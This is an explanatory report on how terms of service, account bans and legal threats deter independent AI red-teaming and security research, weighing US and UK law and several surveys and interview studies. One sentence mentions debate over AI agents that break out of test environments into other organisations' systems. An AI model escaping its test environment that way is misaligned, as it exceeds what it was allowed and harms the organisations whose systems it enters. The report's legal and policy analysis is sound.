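# Evidence that terms of service, account bans and legal threats deter AI and security research

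## How the risk of a ban or a lawsuit can stop research

A chilling effect occurs when people give up or change lawful or socially useful activity because they fear a penalty. Security researchers, who look for flaws in other people's software, have complained of chilling effects for decades, because vendors have sometimes responded to their reports by invoking contract terms and anti-hacking law. Independent AI evaluators, who test released systems without working for the developer, now face similar conditions. They can usually reach a commercial model only through an account, which comes with terms of service.

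Suppose an evaluator wants to find out whether a chatbot will write hate speech when asked in a language that few of its users speak. She plans to send several thousand prompts over a month, from an account she also uses for two other studies. The company's usage policy, which is part of its terms of service, forbids both hate speech and attempts to get round the model's safeguards, so she can't run the test without breaking the policy. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others forbade much of this kind of testing. The field calls it red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its flaws. The company can respond to a breach by closing her account or taking her to court.

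### What she may fear, and from whom

The most likely penalty is an account ban, which the company can impose without going to court. The terms that Longpre and colleagues read in 2024 let developers close an account without giving a reason or hearing an appeal, and the team knew of four companies that had suspended accounts during public-interest research. The harm depends on what other work relies on the account, and in this case a ban would also stop the two other studies.

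The company could also sue for breach of contract. Park and Albert (2024) explain in *A Researcher’s Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* that courts enforce take-it-or-leave-it terms less readily than negotiated agreements, but that someone who has created an account will find it harder to deny being bound. Damages for a minor breach would typically be small, and suing individuals is expensive for a company and hurts its reputation, so most companies disable the account instead. Occasionally, a company may sue even though it expects to lose money, to discourage other researchers. Contract law was still the risk that researchers named most often in *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026).

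The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, penalises accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond the user's authorisation. Federal prosecutors can bring criminal charges under it. Anyone harmed by the access, not only the computer's owner, can also sue if the loss reaches $5,000 within a year.

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. It allows private lawsuits, and criminal charges where someone bypasses a lock wilfully and for financial gain. According to Park and Albert, most courts do not accept fair use as a defence. A temporary exemption protects good-faith security research, which is testing intended to find and fix flaws and designed to avoid harm. But the exemption's 2021 wording covers only work on a lawfully acquired device, or on a system whose owner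 or operator has authorised the work. A chatbot runs on the company's servers, so an evaluator would seem to need the company's permission. Evaluators also can't be sure whether a chatbot's refusals count as a technical lock on a copyrighted work.

Once a researcher publishes a write-up, the company or a person it criticises can sue for defamation over a false statement of fact that damages their reputation. Truth is a complete defence. If the statement is on a matter of public concern, the plaintiff must also show that the author knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. Park and Albert think security findings are likely to count as matters of public concern.

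Fraud law gets less attention. In *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025) describe planning a test of online age-verification systems. They had designed the study with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a US anti-hacking law, in mind, but found that the false data they would have to submit was a harder legal problem. An evaluator who opens a new account under an invented name after a ban may face the same problem.

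### US law since 2021

The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, had searched a police database for licence-plate information in return for money. His login was valid, but department policy allowed searches only for police work. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he had not violated the Act. Under the ruling, a user exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from files, folders or databases that are off limits to that user. Looking at permitted information with a bad motive is not enough. The majority called this a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry.

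The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) notes that the Court, in the opinion's eighth footnote, declined to decide whether only technical barriers can put part of a computer system off limits under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), or whether contracts and policies can too. Breaking a term that limits the purposes for which a customer may use a chatbot looks safe as far as the CFAA is concerned, but the risk is harder to judge when a term puts some part of the service entirely off limits.

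In May 2022 the Justice Department gave federal prosecutors new instructions in *9-48.000*, the section of its manual that covers the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). They should decline to prosecute if the evidence shows that the defendant carried out, and intended, good-faith security research. They also may not charge someone with exceeding authorised access solely for breaking the terms of a web service that is open to the public.

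The US Justice Department's revised charging policy for the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) reduces the risk to evaluators but does not remove it. The department will treat authorisation as over once a company has expressly revoked it, for example in a cease-and-desist letter that the recipient has read and understood. An evaluator who carries on after such a letter is therefore in a worse position than one who merely broke the terms of service. The policy also gives defendants no enforceable rights, and Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out that it does not affect civil claims. It defines good-faith research in terms of a "security flaw or vulnerability", which may well exclude testing whether a chatbot produces hate speech in a minor language. Longpre and colleagues had to widen the definition to include tests for unwanted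 behaviour other than security flaws.

In 2025 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit held in *NRA Group v. Durenleau* that the CFAA does not apply to employees who break workplace computer-use rules. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted an injunction that had kept the AI company Perplexity's shopping agent off Amazon's website. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court reasoned that the customer who directs the agent "accessed" Amazon's computers and that Perplexity probably did not. This reasoning helps companies that build agents but does little for an evaluator, who is the user. The court also expressly left contract claims open.

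The Tenth Circuit's ruling in *Moxie v. Nielsen* makes civil suits under the CFAA easier. Some lower courts had read *Van Buren* as limiting the losses that count under the law to technical harm, such as damage to a system, but the Tenth Circuit rejected that limit. According to the Colorado Bar Association's *Moxie Pest Control Utah LLC v. Nielsen*, the plaintiff had alleged more than $5,000 in costs from investigating a breach. Under this ruling, a company might reach the $5,000 threshold with little more than the staff time it spends working out what an evaluator did.

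Congress may still change the CFAA. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) found lawmakers and lawyers divided over whether the law covers AI agents that break out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. His article, published that October, still quotes the Justice Department's CFAA guidance as current.

*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) reviews ten state measures on advanced AI, four of them already law. None makes researchers liable for anything, but none contains a safe harbor, a rule that shields researchers who meet stated conditions, for good-faith security research that uses an advanced model. Disclose.io expects the measures to affect researchers indirectly, because a developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse an ambiguous request. It labels this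 an inference, and companies were already refusing such requests before the bills existed. A voluntary framework might close some of the gap. *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* (Johnson, 2026) describes one meant to give outside AI researchers legal clarity, but companies are free to ignore it.

So the evaluator with the chatbot is very unlikely to face federal prosecution, but the company can still close her account or sue her over the contract, as it could before 2021.

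### The decision as an inequality

A simple model shows how unlikely penalties can still stop a project. The evaluator goes ahead if

*B* > (*p*₁ × *C*₁) + (*p*₂ × *C*₂) + *K*

where *B* is the benefit of the project to her, *p*₁ is the chance of a ban and *C*₁ its cost, *p*₂ is the chance of a lawsuit and *C*₂ its cost, and *K* is the cost of precautions such as legal advice or a separate account.

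Suppose, using invented numbers, that a project would bring a researcher a benefit of 10. A 2% chance of a ban that would mean a loss of 200 adds an expected loss of 4. A 0.1% chance of a lawsuit that would mean a loss of 5,000 adds 5, and precautions add 2. The total of 11 exceeds the benefit, so she drops the project, even though she has about a 98% chance of avoiding both a ban and a lawsuit. Removing the risk of a ban would lower the total to 7, and removing the risk of a lawsuit instead would lower it to 6, so either change would make the project worth doing.

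The result is very sensitive to the chance of a suit. If that chance were 0.08% instead of 0.1%, the costs would equal the benefit, and any lower chance would reverse the decision. An evaluator can't tell those two probabilities apart and has to rely on an estimate, which could easily change by more than that difference after a single story about a colleague who received a lawyer's letter. A fuller model would also have a separate term for threats, because researchers told Pisaniello and colleagues that legal threats are disruptive and expensive even when the legal basis is doubtful and no suit follows.

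*B* includes only her own benefit, so she still drops the project if she would gain 10 from the finding and the chatbot's users would gain 100. Someone else may also make the decision for her. Park and Albert observe that institutions such as universities often prefer to avoid risk even when the research is common practice and probably legal, which is equivalent to using a larger *p*₂ or *C*₂ in the formula.

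A researcher can usually choose a milder project instead of doing nothing, which has been the only alternative so far. Suppose she could test the chatbot for rudeness instead of hate speech, with a benefit of 7. The chance of a ban falls to 0.5% and the chance of a lawsuit to 0.02%. Each of these risks subtracts 1 from the benefit, and so do precautions. These numbers are also invented. The table gives the expected net benefit.

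| Risks that remain | Hate-speech test | Rudeness test |
|---|---|---|
| Ban and lawsuit | −1 | 4 |
| Lawsuit only | 3 | 5 |
| Ban only | 4 | 5 |
| Neither | 8 | 6 |

Removing one of the two risks makes the hate-speech test worth doing, but she would still choose the rudeness test. She runs the study she first had in mind only when both risks are gone. With other numbers, one protection might be enough, but the example illustrates why Longpre and colleagues asked companies for both a legal safe harbor against lawsuits and a technical one against account bans, since a company that promises not to sue can still close an account.

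### What counts as deterrence

The most obvious response to these risks is to drop a project, but a researcher may instead avoid a particular target. Longpre and colleagues noticed that much red teaming concentrated on Meta's Llama models, which people can download and run on their own machines without an account that could be banned. Fear of a ban explains only part of this pattern, because OpenAI's models were also popular, for other reasons. A researcher may also keep the target but change the method, as with the rudeness test, or wait to see what happens to whoever goes first.

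Researchers also respond to these risks after the work is done. Some withhold results or show them only to a few close colleagues. Security researchers sometimes go further and stockpile vulnerabilities, telling neither the vendor nor the public. Others publish anonymously. The public then gets the finding, but the author gives up the credit, which is often a large part of *B*, and readers can't ask the author questions.

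These responses differ greatly in how much harm they do. A month's delay to a study of rudeness does little harm compared with what might happen if nobody reports a serious flaw. Survey results can't distinguish between these responses if people are asked only whether legal risk has "affected" their work.

Some caution is not a chilling effect. Terms of service are working as intended when they stop someone who wanted to generate hate speech in order to post it. Nor is it a chilling effect when an evaluator drops a test because the grant ran out, or when a researcher consults a lawyer and then runs the study as planned, though the consultation adds to the study's cost. Cases in which fear was one reason among several are harder to judge, and often only the researcher could say how much it mattered.

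When researchers drop a study because they fear a ban or a lawsuit, there is no paper, ban or court file to record it. If they run a milder study instead, they need not mention the original in their paper. Even a successful legal threat may stay private, because the company has no reason to sue a researcher who complies. Counts of bans and lawsuits are therefore a poor guide to how much research is deterred. A low count could mean that companies rarely punish researchers, or that researchers are so worried that they avoid work companies might punish.

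The remaining option is to ask people, but their accounts are incomplete. Longpre and colleagues based their account of the field on informal discussions among themselves and colleagues, and they acknowledge that it leaves out people who chose not to do safety research or whom legal uncertainty deterred. Lawyers hear from a different group, the researchers who sought help. Some of the lawyers who spoke to Pisaniello and colleagues had helped hundreds of researchers and still said they lacked a complete picture.

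## Surveys of security researchers about legal fear

Surveys can reach researchers who never spoke to a lawyer. Six surveys published between 2016 and 2026 asked security researchers about legal risk. The respondents mostly worked on conventional security rather than AI models, and none of the surveys gave a figure for fear of account bans. All six found some legal worry, but their main figures range from about a fifth to four-fifths of respondents. Much of that variation comes from how the questions were worded.

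### Hesitating to report a flaw

In 2015 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, brought together software companies, security researchers and civil-liberties groups to discuss how people should report security flaws. One of the working groups, the Awareness and Adoption Group, ran an online survey and published the results in 2016 as *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*. Its members, all volunteers, advertised the survey through the press, social media, industry associations and their own contacts. They received answers from 414 researchers, about half in the United States. The group expected selection bias, because people who had already dealt with disclosure were more likely to hear of the survey and take part.

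Of the researchers surveyed, 60% ticked "I am concerned that I may be threatened with legal action" when asked what "reasons for hesitation" came to mind as they decided whether to report a vulnerability they had found. They could tick any of seven reasons, which also included lack of support from an employer, misuse of the finding by criminals and the time it would take. The question appears in the report's appendix.

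The group reworded this result in its own report. The summary describes it as a reason why researchers might not work with a vendor, and the main text describes it as a fear of legal proceedings. Neither description matches the survey question, since a researcher can hesitate and then report the flaw anyway.

Most respondents did report what they found. According to the group, 92% generally coordinated with the vendor or a go-between, 4% typically went straight to the public, and 4%, or about 17 people, typically told nobody. Even if all 17 kept quiet for legal reasons, they would be a small fraction of the roughly 250 who hesitated. Although the passage is headed "Legal concerns remain a barrier", the group concluded that fear of legal action was "not a barrier per se" but might push researchers away from their usual way of disclosing.

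The 4% figure could still understate how often researchers leave flaws unreported. Respondents described their usual behaviour, so a researcher who reports nine flaws but not the tenth would count as someone who reports. The question about hesitation also covers only flaws that researchers have already found, so its results miss research that nobody began.

The answers are also hard to interpret because respondents could tick every option that applied. In a different question, 60.7% of researchers said their communication with vendors was mostly productive and 54.7% said it was mostly frustrating, so at least 15% said both, presumably with different vendors in mind. A tick beside legal action may likewise reflect one bad experience or a general worry, and the answers don't show which.

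### Leaving a target alone

A survey from the University of California, San Diego, came closer to asking about research that never happened. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, had argued in a US copyright proceeding that supporters of a research exemption had offered very little evidence of researchers declining to do good-faith testing. Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues set out to collect such evidence in *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (2017). Alongside the survey, they tested how 75 companies responded to requests for permission.

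The team collected names from the public archives of mailing lists about vulnerabilities and invited 1,369 people. The invitation described a study of the challenges that vulnerability researchers face and did not mention the law. Of those invited, 158 opened the survey, 139 said they studied vulnerabilities, and 110 gave usable answers. That is 8% of the people invited, and the views of the rest are unknown.

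Respondents first rated five possible reasons why they had chosen not to study a particular target, using a slider from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Just over 38% agreed or strongly agreed that "concerns with legal challenges" were a reason.

On the next page, the team asked whether respondents had ever feared legal action, such as a cease-and-desist letter or a lawsuit, because of their vulnerability research. About 49% said yes. Only these people saw a follow-up question, which asked whether the fear had prevented them from engaging in a research project or prompted them to modify one. Of them, 53% said yes. As a share of the whole sample, that is

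0.49 × 0.53 ≈ 0.26

or about 29 people, compared with about 42 who had agreed with the slider statement. So the same survey appears to give two answers, 26% and 38%, to much the same question.

Nearly all of the gap arises because the follow-up question was asked only of respondents who had feared legal action. Of those respondents, 54.5% agreed with the slider statement, almost the same as the 53% who said yes to the follow-up. About a quarter of the respondents who had never feared legal action also agreed that legal concerns had made them leave a target unstudied, but the 26% excludes them because they were not asked the follow-up.

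A researcher can avoid a product on legal grounds without ever fearing legal action, for example by seeing that its licence forbids reverse engineering and picking another product. The wording may also matter, because "concerns with legal challenges" is milder than "feared legal action" and could include an employer's objections.

The two questions also picked out partly different people. Of the 29 or so who said that fear had stopped or changed a project, 69%, or about 20, had agreed with the slider statement. The other nine may have changed how they worked without giving up the target. These figures allow several estimates of how many researchers legal risk affected:

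| How a respondent counts as affected | Approximate number | Share of the 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the slider statement and reported a stopped or changed project | 20 | 18% |
| Reported a stopped or changed project | 29 | 26% |
| Agreed with the slider statement | 42 | 38% |
| Either | 51 | 46% |

The numbers of people are calculated from the published percentages and could be off by one or two. The 38% figure is the better measure of whether researchers have avoided a target, because everyone had the chance to answer. The 26% figure leaves out people who were cautious before they felt any fear.

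Respondents described some of the changes in written comments. More than 15 said they had dropped research on such targets. Others had already found something but told neither the vendor nor the public. One respondent had destroyed their notes, and another wrote, "I sat on a vuln for a decade." Several had released their findings anonymously. All of these people fall into a single category in the follow-up question.

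### Legal risk compared with other obstacles

Gamero-Garrido and colleagues asked researchers how far they agreed that legal concerns had once ruled out a target. Respondents might have agreed just as readily with any other plausible reason, so the survey included four other statements, called distractors. These gave different reasons for passing over a target: it was not a popular product, relevant data was out of reach, the respondent lacked computing infrastructure, or the work would take too long. The distractors provided a baseline and made the survey's purpose less obvious, so respondents were less likely to give the answer they thought the team wanted. The five statements appeared in random order, and respondents had to click on every slider, even to leave it in the middle.

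Nearly a quarter of respondents strongly agreed with the legal statement. They were 1.5 times as likely to strongly agree with it as with the average distractor. If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time (*p* = 0.034). Fourteen percent of respondents strongly agreed with the legal statement and none of the other four.

Strong disagreement was also slightly more common, with 40 people strongly disagreeing with the legal statement against an average of 35.5 for the distractors. The researchers therefore used Levene's test, which compares how widely two sets of answers are spread, and found that answers about legal concerns were more spread out than the distractor answers taken together (*p* < 0.001). A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, showed no significant difference. The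 researchers suspect that it missed a difference confined to the two ends of the scale, which is plausible because the test is known to be weak there.

The evidence for a wider spread is weaker when the legal statement is compared with each distractor separately. The four *p*-values range from 0.009 to 0.052, and only one would be significant after a standard correction for four comparisons. The survey reasonably supports the claim that legal concerns rule out targets for a minority of researchers, and do so somewhat more often than the other obstacles. It gives much weaker support for the claim that legal risk is a different kind of obstacle.

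Legal risk ranked far lower among bug hunters, who look for flaws to earn rewards from companies' "bug bounty" programmes. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues ran three linked studies for *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (2023). They first asked 56 hunters to list everything that affected their work, which produced 54 factors. Then 159 hunters rated each factor's importance to them on a seven-point scale. Most of these respondents were probably among the 586 hunters whom the team contacted on Twitter because they had recently published a bug report. Finally, the team interviewed 24 hunters.

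The team did not average the ratings, because the step from "moderately" to "very" important may not equal the step from "very" to "extremely". Instead, they used only which of two factors each person had rated higher, and fitted a model that gives every factor a worth, π. The probability that a hunter prefers factor *j* to factor *k* is

π*ⱼ* / (π*ⱼ* + π*ₖ*)

Fear of legal threats ranked 15th among 16 challenges for bug hunters, with a modeled worth of 0.028. Poor responsiveness from companies ranked first, with 0.130. These values imply that a hunter would rate poor responsiveness as the bigger of the two challenges about 82% of the time.

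Yet the same hunters valued a safe harbor, meaning a company's promise not to take legal action. It ranked fourth of ten benefits of bug bounties and fifth of 15 factors in choosing a programme. In the model, its worth as a benefit was 0.118, against 0.191 for money, which implies that 38% of hunters would rank the promise above money. In the interviews, 16 of the 24 hunters said that programmes without a safe harbor were risky, and six would not consider joining one. Four others avoided only companies that had sued hunters before.

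Bug bounty programmes invite hunters to test, so hunters can consider legal threats a small problem and still want a safe harbor, the promise that helps prevent them. One interviewee did not check for a safe harbor because every programme on the platform HackerOne should already have one. Others thought that threats were rare, or that hunters were responsible for staying within the law.

Few hunters mentioned the law unprompted. Of the 56 in the listing study, four named safe harbor as a benefit and two named legal threats as a challenge. Akgul and colleagues suggest that hunters may notice a safe harbor mainly when it is missing. They also acknowledge that they probably missed people who wanted to take part in bug bounties but could not. Their ranking is therefore good evidence about researchers who work by invitation, but not about those who test a product without one.

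### What researchers do after a threat

In the San Diego survey, 22% of respondents had received a legal threat over their vulnerability research, and two people (about 2%) had been defendants in court. Of the roughly 24 who had been threatened, half strongly agreed that legal concerns had kept them from studying a target, while 29% strongly disagreed. One respondent saw a threat as an attempt "to scare me into shutting up" and did the opposite.

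Of the 42 researchers who agreed with the slider statement that they had avoided a target, about 13 had received a threat and roughly 29 never had. Those who had not been threatened may have been reacting to what had happened to colleagues or to what they knew of the law.

In *Under Pressure*, Doe and Whittaker (2026) asked more directly what happened after a threat. Both are journalists who cover security, and Doe writes under a pseudonym. They publicised an online form on their own sites and on social media between 20 December 2025 and 18 January 2026, and received 112 responses, 90 from security researchers and 22 from journalists. Unlike the San Diego team, they announced that the survey was about threats, and they expected this to attract people who had been threatened.

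In the report, 44% of respondents said the fear of threats had affected their research or reporting, and 63% of those who received a legal threat did not retract or change their work. At one point the report also gives 69% as the share of all respondents who had received a legal threat, but the base must be the 86 people who had received a threat of any kind. The breakdown by occupation confirms this, because 52% of the researchers and 55% of the journalists had received a legal threat, which makes about 59 people, or 69% of 86. Since the report's percentages have different bases, the table puts the main results on a common base, assuming that everyone who had received a legal threat answered the questions about what they did next.

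| Response | Reported share | Base | People | Share of all 112 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had received any threat | 77% | 112 | 86 | 77% |
| They or their employer had received a legal threat | 69% | 86 | 59 | 53% |
| Consulted a lawyer after a legal threat | 73% | 59 | 43 | 38% |
| Did not retract or change work after a legal threat | 63% | 59 | 37 | 33% |
| Retracted or changed work after a legal threat | 37% | 59 | 22 | 20% |
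| Fear of threats had affected their work | 44% | 112 | 49 | 44% |

So more than a third of those who received a legal threat retracted or changed something. A threat that works that often is an effective way to suppress findings, even though Doe and Whittaker fairly emphasise the majority of respondents who changed nothing. Some respondents said their employer had made the decision to give in because it did not want a lawsuit, and others had no lawyer or employer to support them.

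The 44% can't be used to measure legal deterrence. The question was about "the fear of threats", and the survey also covered threats from criminals, which 39 respondents had received. Some of the fear was of physical violence: one organisation temporarily refused to mention a particular gang in public, in case gang members attacked staff or their families. The 44% also includes journalists.

However, the retraction figure excludes some responses that the broader question would include. One researcher who had received legal demands and a subpoena wrote, "I do not submit anything with my name on it now." Someone who responds this way may never have retracted anything.

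The San Diego team reported that 22% of security researchers had received legal threats. Nine years later, Doe and Whittaker reported 52%, in a survey they believed was the first to measure this. The increase does not show that threats have become more common, because the later survey advertised its subject and also counted threats against a respondent's employer.

### Surveys by a campaign for law reform

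The highest figures come from Britain, where the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime whatever the motive. The CyberUp Campaign, a coalition of security companies and their supporters, has run several surveys on the subject. It wants Parliament to add a defence for legitimate security work.

The CyberUp Campaign and techUK, a technology trade association, recruited respondents for *Time for reform?* (2020) through their newsletters, mailing lists and social media. They received 46 responses, 11 of them on behalf of organisations. Eighty percent of respondents had worried about breaking the law when researching vulnerabilities or investigating attackers. Among individual researchers (at most 35 people), 58% said the UK's Computer Misuse Act had been a barrier to research by them or their colleagues.

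In the most useful part of the 2020 survey, respondents said whether they thought various routine activities were illegal. They disagreed about port scanning, which means checking which of a computer's network connections are open: 38% thought it breached the Act and 44% thought it did not. They also disagreed about vulnerability research on products whose makers have no published policy for receiving reports. Some respondents must be wrong about the law, so some of the deterrence may come from misunderstanding it.

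The CyberUp Campaign's next survey, published as *Bringing the UK's cyber laws into the 21st century* (2023), received 79 responses. But the figure that received the most attention, that 60% of respondents considered the Act a barrier to their work, is based on 25 people. The finding that 71% of threat intelligence researchers were concerned about accidentally breaking the Act is based on 14 people and includes those who were concerned only "occasionally".

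Respondents to the 2023 survey also said they had abandoned or never started about a third of their threat intelligence investigations because of the Act, and had halted over a third of their vulnerability research. The losses would be large if these figures held across the industry. The campaign concluded from them that the benefits of British vulnerability research would have been at least three times as great under a better law. The figures do not support this, because if the Act halts a third of the work, removing it would raise output from two-thirds to the whole, an increase of half. For the benefits to triple, the abandoned work would have to be far more valuable than the finished work.

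The campaign's economic estimate has a similar problem. Six of 20 respondents said that their organisations had lost contracts or customers because of the Act. The campaign applied this 30% to the revenue of the whole British security industry and concluded that "up to £3 billion" was at risk. This calculation treats a firm that lost one contract as if it might lose all its business.

The campaign and techUK commissioned the 2020 survey, according to ITPro's *80% of cyber professionals say the Computer Misuse Act is working against them*. The 2023 report names no outside funder. The campaign includes representatives from the security companies NCC Group, WithSecure, McAfee and Trend Micro, according to Computer Weekly. NCC Group, a founding member, has a commercial as well as a legal interest in the campaign. Its *Annual Report 2022* (2022) says that its role "engenders trust" among customers.

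In the introduction to *CyberUp's 2024 Survey on the Computer Misuse Act 1990* (2024), the CyberUp Campaign told respondents that their answers would help build a case to the new government for updating the Act. Its appeal for responses, on its *Latest News* page, asked for "indisputable evidence" that would convince decision-makers. People who want the law changed have a reason to respond to such an appeal and to describe the law's effects as serious. Their accounts may still be true, and the confusion over port scanning is hard to attribute to campaigning. But the percentages describe a few dozen people whom the campaign reached through its own channels, and should not be taken to represent British researchers in general.

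### Worry, experience and changed conduct

Together, the surveys asked researchers what they worried about, what had happened to them, and what they had done as a result. The table groups the main answers into these three categories. Percentages are of all respondents unless otherwise noted.

| Survey | Worry | Experience | Changed conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA group, 2016 | 60% named legal threats as a reason to hesitate | No figure | 4% typically told nobody about flaws, for any reason |
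| Gamero-Garrido and colleagues | 49% had feared legal action | 22% threatened, 2% sued | 38% left a target unstudied; 26% stopped or changed a project through fear |
| Doe and Whittaker | Asked only of those who had received threats | 53% threatened, counting employers | 20% retracted or changed work after a legal threat |
| Akgul and colleagues | Legal threats 15th of 16 challenges | No figure | 6 of 24 interviewees would not consider a programme without a safe harbor |
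| CyberUp and techUK, 2020 | 80% had worried about breaking the law | No figure | 58% of individual researchers called the Act a barrier to them or colleagues |
| CyberUp, 2023 | 71% of 14 researchers were concerned about breaking the Act by accident | No figure | About a third of threat intelligence investigations dropped or never started |

The San Diego survey is the most useful for comparing these measures because the same people answered questions about all of them. About half had felt fear, over a third had avoided a target, about a fifth had received a threat and almost none had been to court. Treating the fear figure as the share of researchers whom the law has stopped overstates the effect.

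Some of the questions about conduct are also imprecise. The British question covers a barrier to respondents "or their colleagues", so several people from the same office could answer yes because of one abandoned project. Doe and Whittaker asked whether fear had "affected" work, so a yes could mean either a short delay or an abandoned project. The San Diego slider is more specific because it covers both the decision and the reason, but its accuracy still depends on researchers knowing why they made a choice. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues acknowledge that a researcher may find several reasons hard to separate.

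Almost none of the questions asked how often researchers had changed their plans. In the San Diego survey, someone who passed over one product in ten years could give the same answer as someone who avoided every product with a restrictive licence. *Under Pressure* also asked whether something had "ever" happened in its questions about retraction and the effects of fear. Researchers with long careers are more likely to answer yes to such questions, and 62% of the researchers who responded had worked in the field for at least seven years. Only the 2023 CyberUp survey estimated the proportion of work lost, and its sample is the weakest of the six in the table.

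## Interviews about abandoned projects and hidden findings

None of the six surveys followed a project from the first worry to the final decision. An interviewer can do this by asking what the researcher had planned, when the legal problem came up, who made the decision and what became of the work. A follow-up question is usually enough to establish whether fear delayed a project by a week or led to the loss of a year's results. Interviewees can also give reasons that a survey form doesn't list. But few people take part in interview studies, and they describe such different events that adding up their answers would mean little.

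### Twenty researchers on how they choose projects

Joseph Lorenzo Hall and Stan Adams interviewed 20 security researchers, half of them academics, for *Taking the Pulse of Hacking* (2018). They asked what the researchers considered when starting new projects, and how far threats had chilled their own or their colleagues' work. Hall and Adams worked for the Center for Democracy & Technology (2017), a US non-profit that was running a two-year project on security research with a Hewlett Foundation grant. The organisation had already published a report on how the law should change, so it had a position before the results came out. Schneier (2018) reproduces its announcement of the results in *The DMCA and its Chilling Effects on Research*.

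Hall and Adams used snowball recruitment, starting with a few people and asking them to suggest others. This method suits a group whose members aren't listed in any register and may distrust strangers. However, people tend to suggest those they know, who may work on similar problems and have heard the same stories. According to Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities*, the interviewees also talked about the experiences of people in their immediate networks, so two of them could have described the same incident.

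Nearly half of the interviewees said that the DMCA posed a significant legal risk, according to Gizmodo's *New Study Makes Clear Just How Risky It Is*. That is only eight or nine people. Most were confident that they could tell when a project might fall under the Act, but few were confident about what it would then allow. A researcher who is unsure can stay safe by avoiding every project that the Act might cover, including the lawful ones. At least one interviewee said that the uncertainty had affected whether they considered such work.

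The interviewees disagreed about terms of service. Some avoided any product that required them to accept terms or a licence, because they believed a breach could lead to prosecution under the CFAA. They had more reason to worry in 2018 than they would now, since *Van Buren* and the Justice Department's charging policy came later. Others thought the terms were unenforceable and went ahead with their research. They were probably too confident, because companies could still sue them for breach of contract or ban their accounts.

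Many of the researchers had made rules for themselves. They tried not to enter computers without authorisation, take information from them or harm them, which is close to what the CFAA forbids. Those who scanned networks added a note to their scanning machines saying who they were and what the scan was for, and they collected little or no data. The researchers said they followed such rules to reduce legal risk, to protect third parties, and to protect their own or their field's reputation.

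Some of these rules limit research more than others. A note explaining a scan takes a few minutes to write and may spare a network administrator some alarm, while refusing to collect data may leave a researcher unable to tell how serious a flaw is. Because researchers' motives are mixed, it is also hard to predict how a change in the law would affect their behavior. Someone who avoids collecting strangers' data to protect those strangers would presumably continue to do so under a more lenient law. Some interviewees also passed over projects or withheld tools they had built, but these decisions were not chilling effects because the interviewees made them out of concern that the work could harm society or particular groups of people.

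Hall and Adams found that nearly every documented case of a researcher being treated badly involved disclosure, when the researcher tells the vendor or the public about a flaw. Some interviewees responded by using an intermediary, and others by not publishing at all. The pattern arises partly because a company can hardly threaten someone over research it doesn't know about. Still, it means that fear can deter researchers after they have done most of the work.

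### How Park and Thomas found their interviewees

For *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers who had experienced legal risk in the United States or the United Kingdom. They also interviewed eight professionals, including lawyers, who have collectively helped thousands of researchers in legal difficulty. The 36 researchers discussed 130 projects and incidents from more than three decades. The article by Pisaniello and colleagues summarizes this study by Park, Thomas and a third author, so the two publications are one piece of evidence.

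The pair looked for participants in several places, including the online forum of disclose.io, which promotes legal protection for security researchers. In *Research on legal risk experiences*, Park asked to hear from anyone who had experienced legal risk under US or UK law and could spare an hour or two. Park welcomed both good and bad experiences, including cases in which a researcher had thought seriously about the law and nothing more had happened, so the 130 projects and incidents can't all be counted as abandoned projects. Park encouraged readers to pass the message on, and someone replied on behalf of disclose.io, offering to help find participants.

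Disclose.io later described the study in *Above the Parapets*, but it is not a neutral reviewer, because Park and Thomas recommend it by name as a source of help for companies. The interviews with 44 people took place between November 2024 and January 2026 and lasted 54 hours in total, or about an hour and a quarter per person.

The study can't show how common any response is. Park and Thomas sought out people who had faced legal risk, so even if 30 of the 36 had abandoned a project, that wouldn't mean most security researchers had. The sample may also miss some of the worst cases. A researcher who left the field ten years ago is unlikely to read a security forum, and one who signed a confidential settlement may not be free to talk. Pisaniello and colleagues acknowledge that the accounts vary too much to compare numerically, and that their own claims about trends rely largely on participants'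 impressions.

To protect the participants, Park and Thomas left out much of the context of each quotation and did not indicate which quotations came from the same person. This was sensible, since some participants had faced criminal charges, but readers often can't follow one project from start to finish or tell whether two remarks describe the same event.

The interviews can establish that terms of service, account bans or legal threats lead some researchers to abandon projects or hide findings, and how this happens. A few credible accounts can supply some of the evidence that the Business Software Alliance found missing, but they don't show whether the problem is large.

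### What became of the work

Participants told Park and Thomas that they had abandoned projects, avoided whole areas of research and kept results to themselves. One had withdrawn a talk: "I just bowed and pulled the talk, simple as that." Another said that legal risk "makes my life painful" and was driving them away from their research area. The finding in a withdrawn talk still exists, and the vendor may already know about it, but when someone leaves a field, it loses all the work they would have done there, and nobody can say what that would have been.

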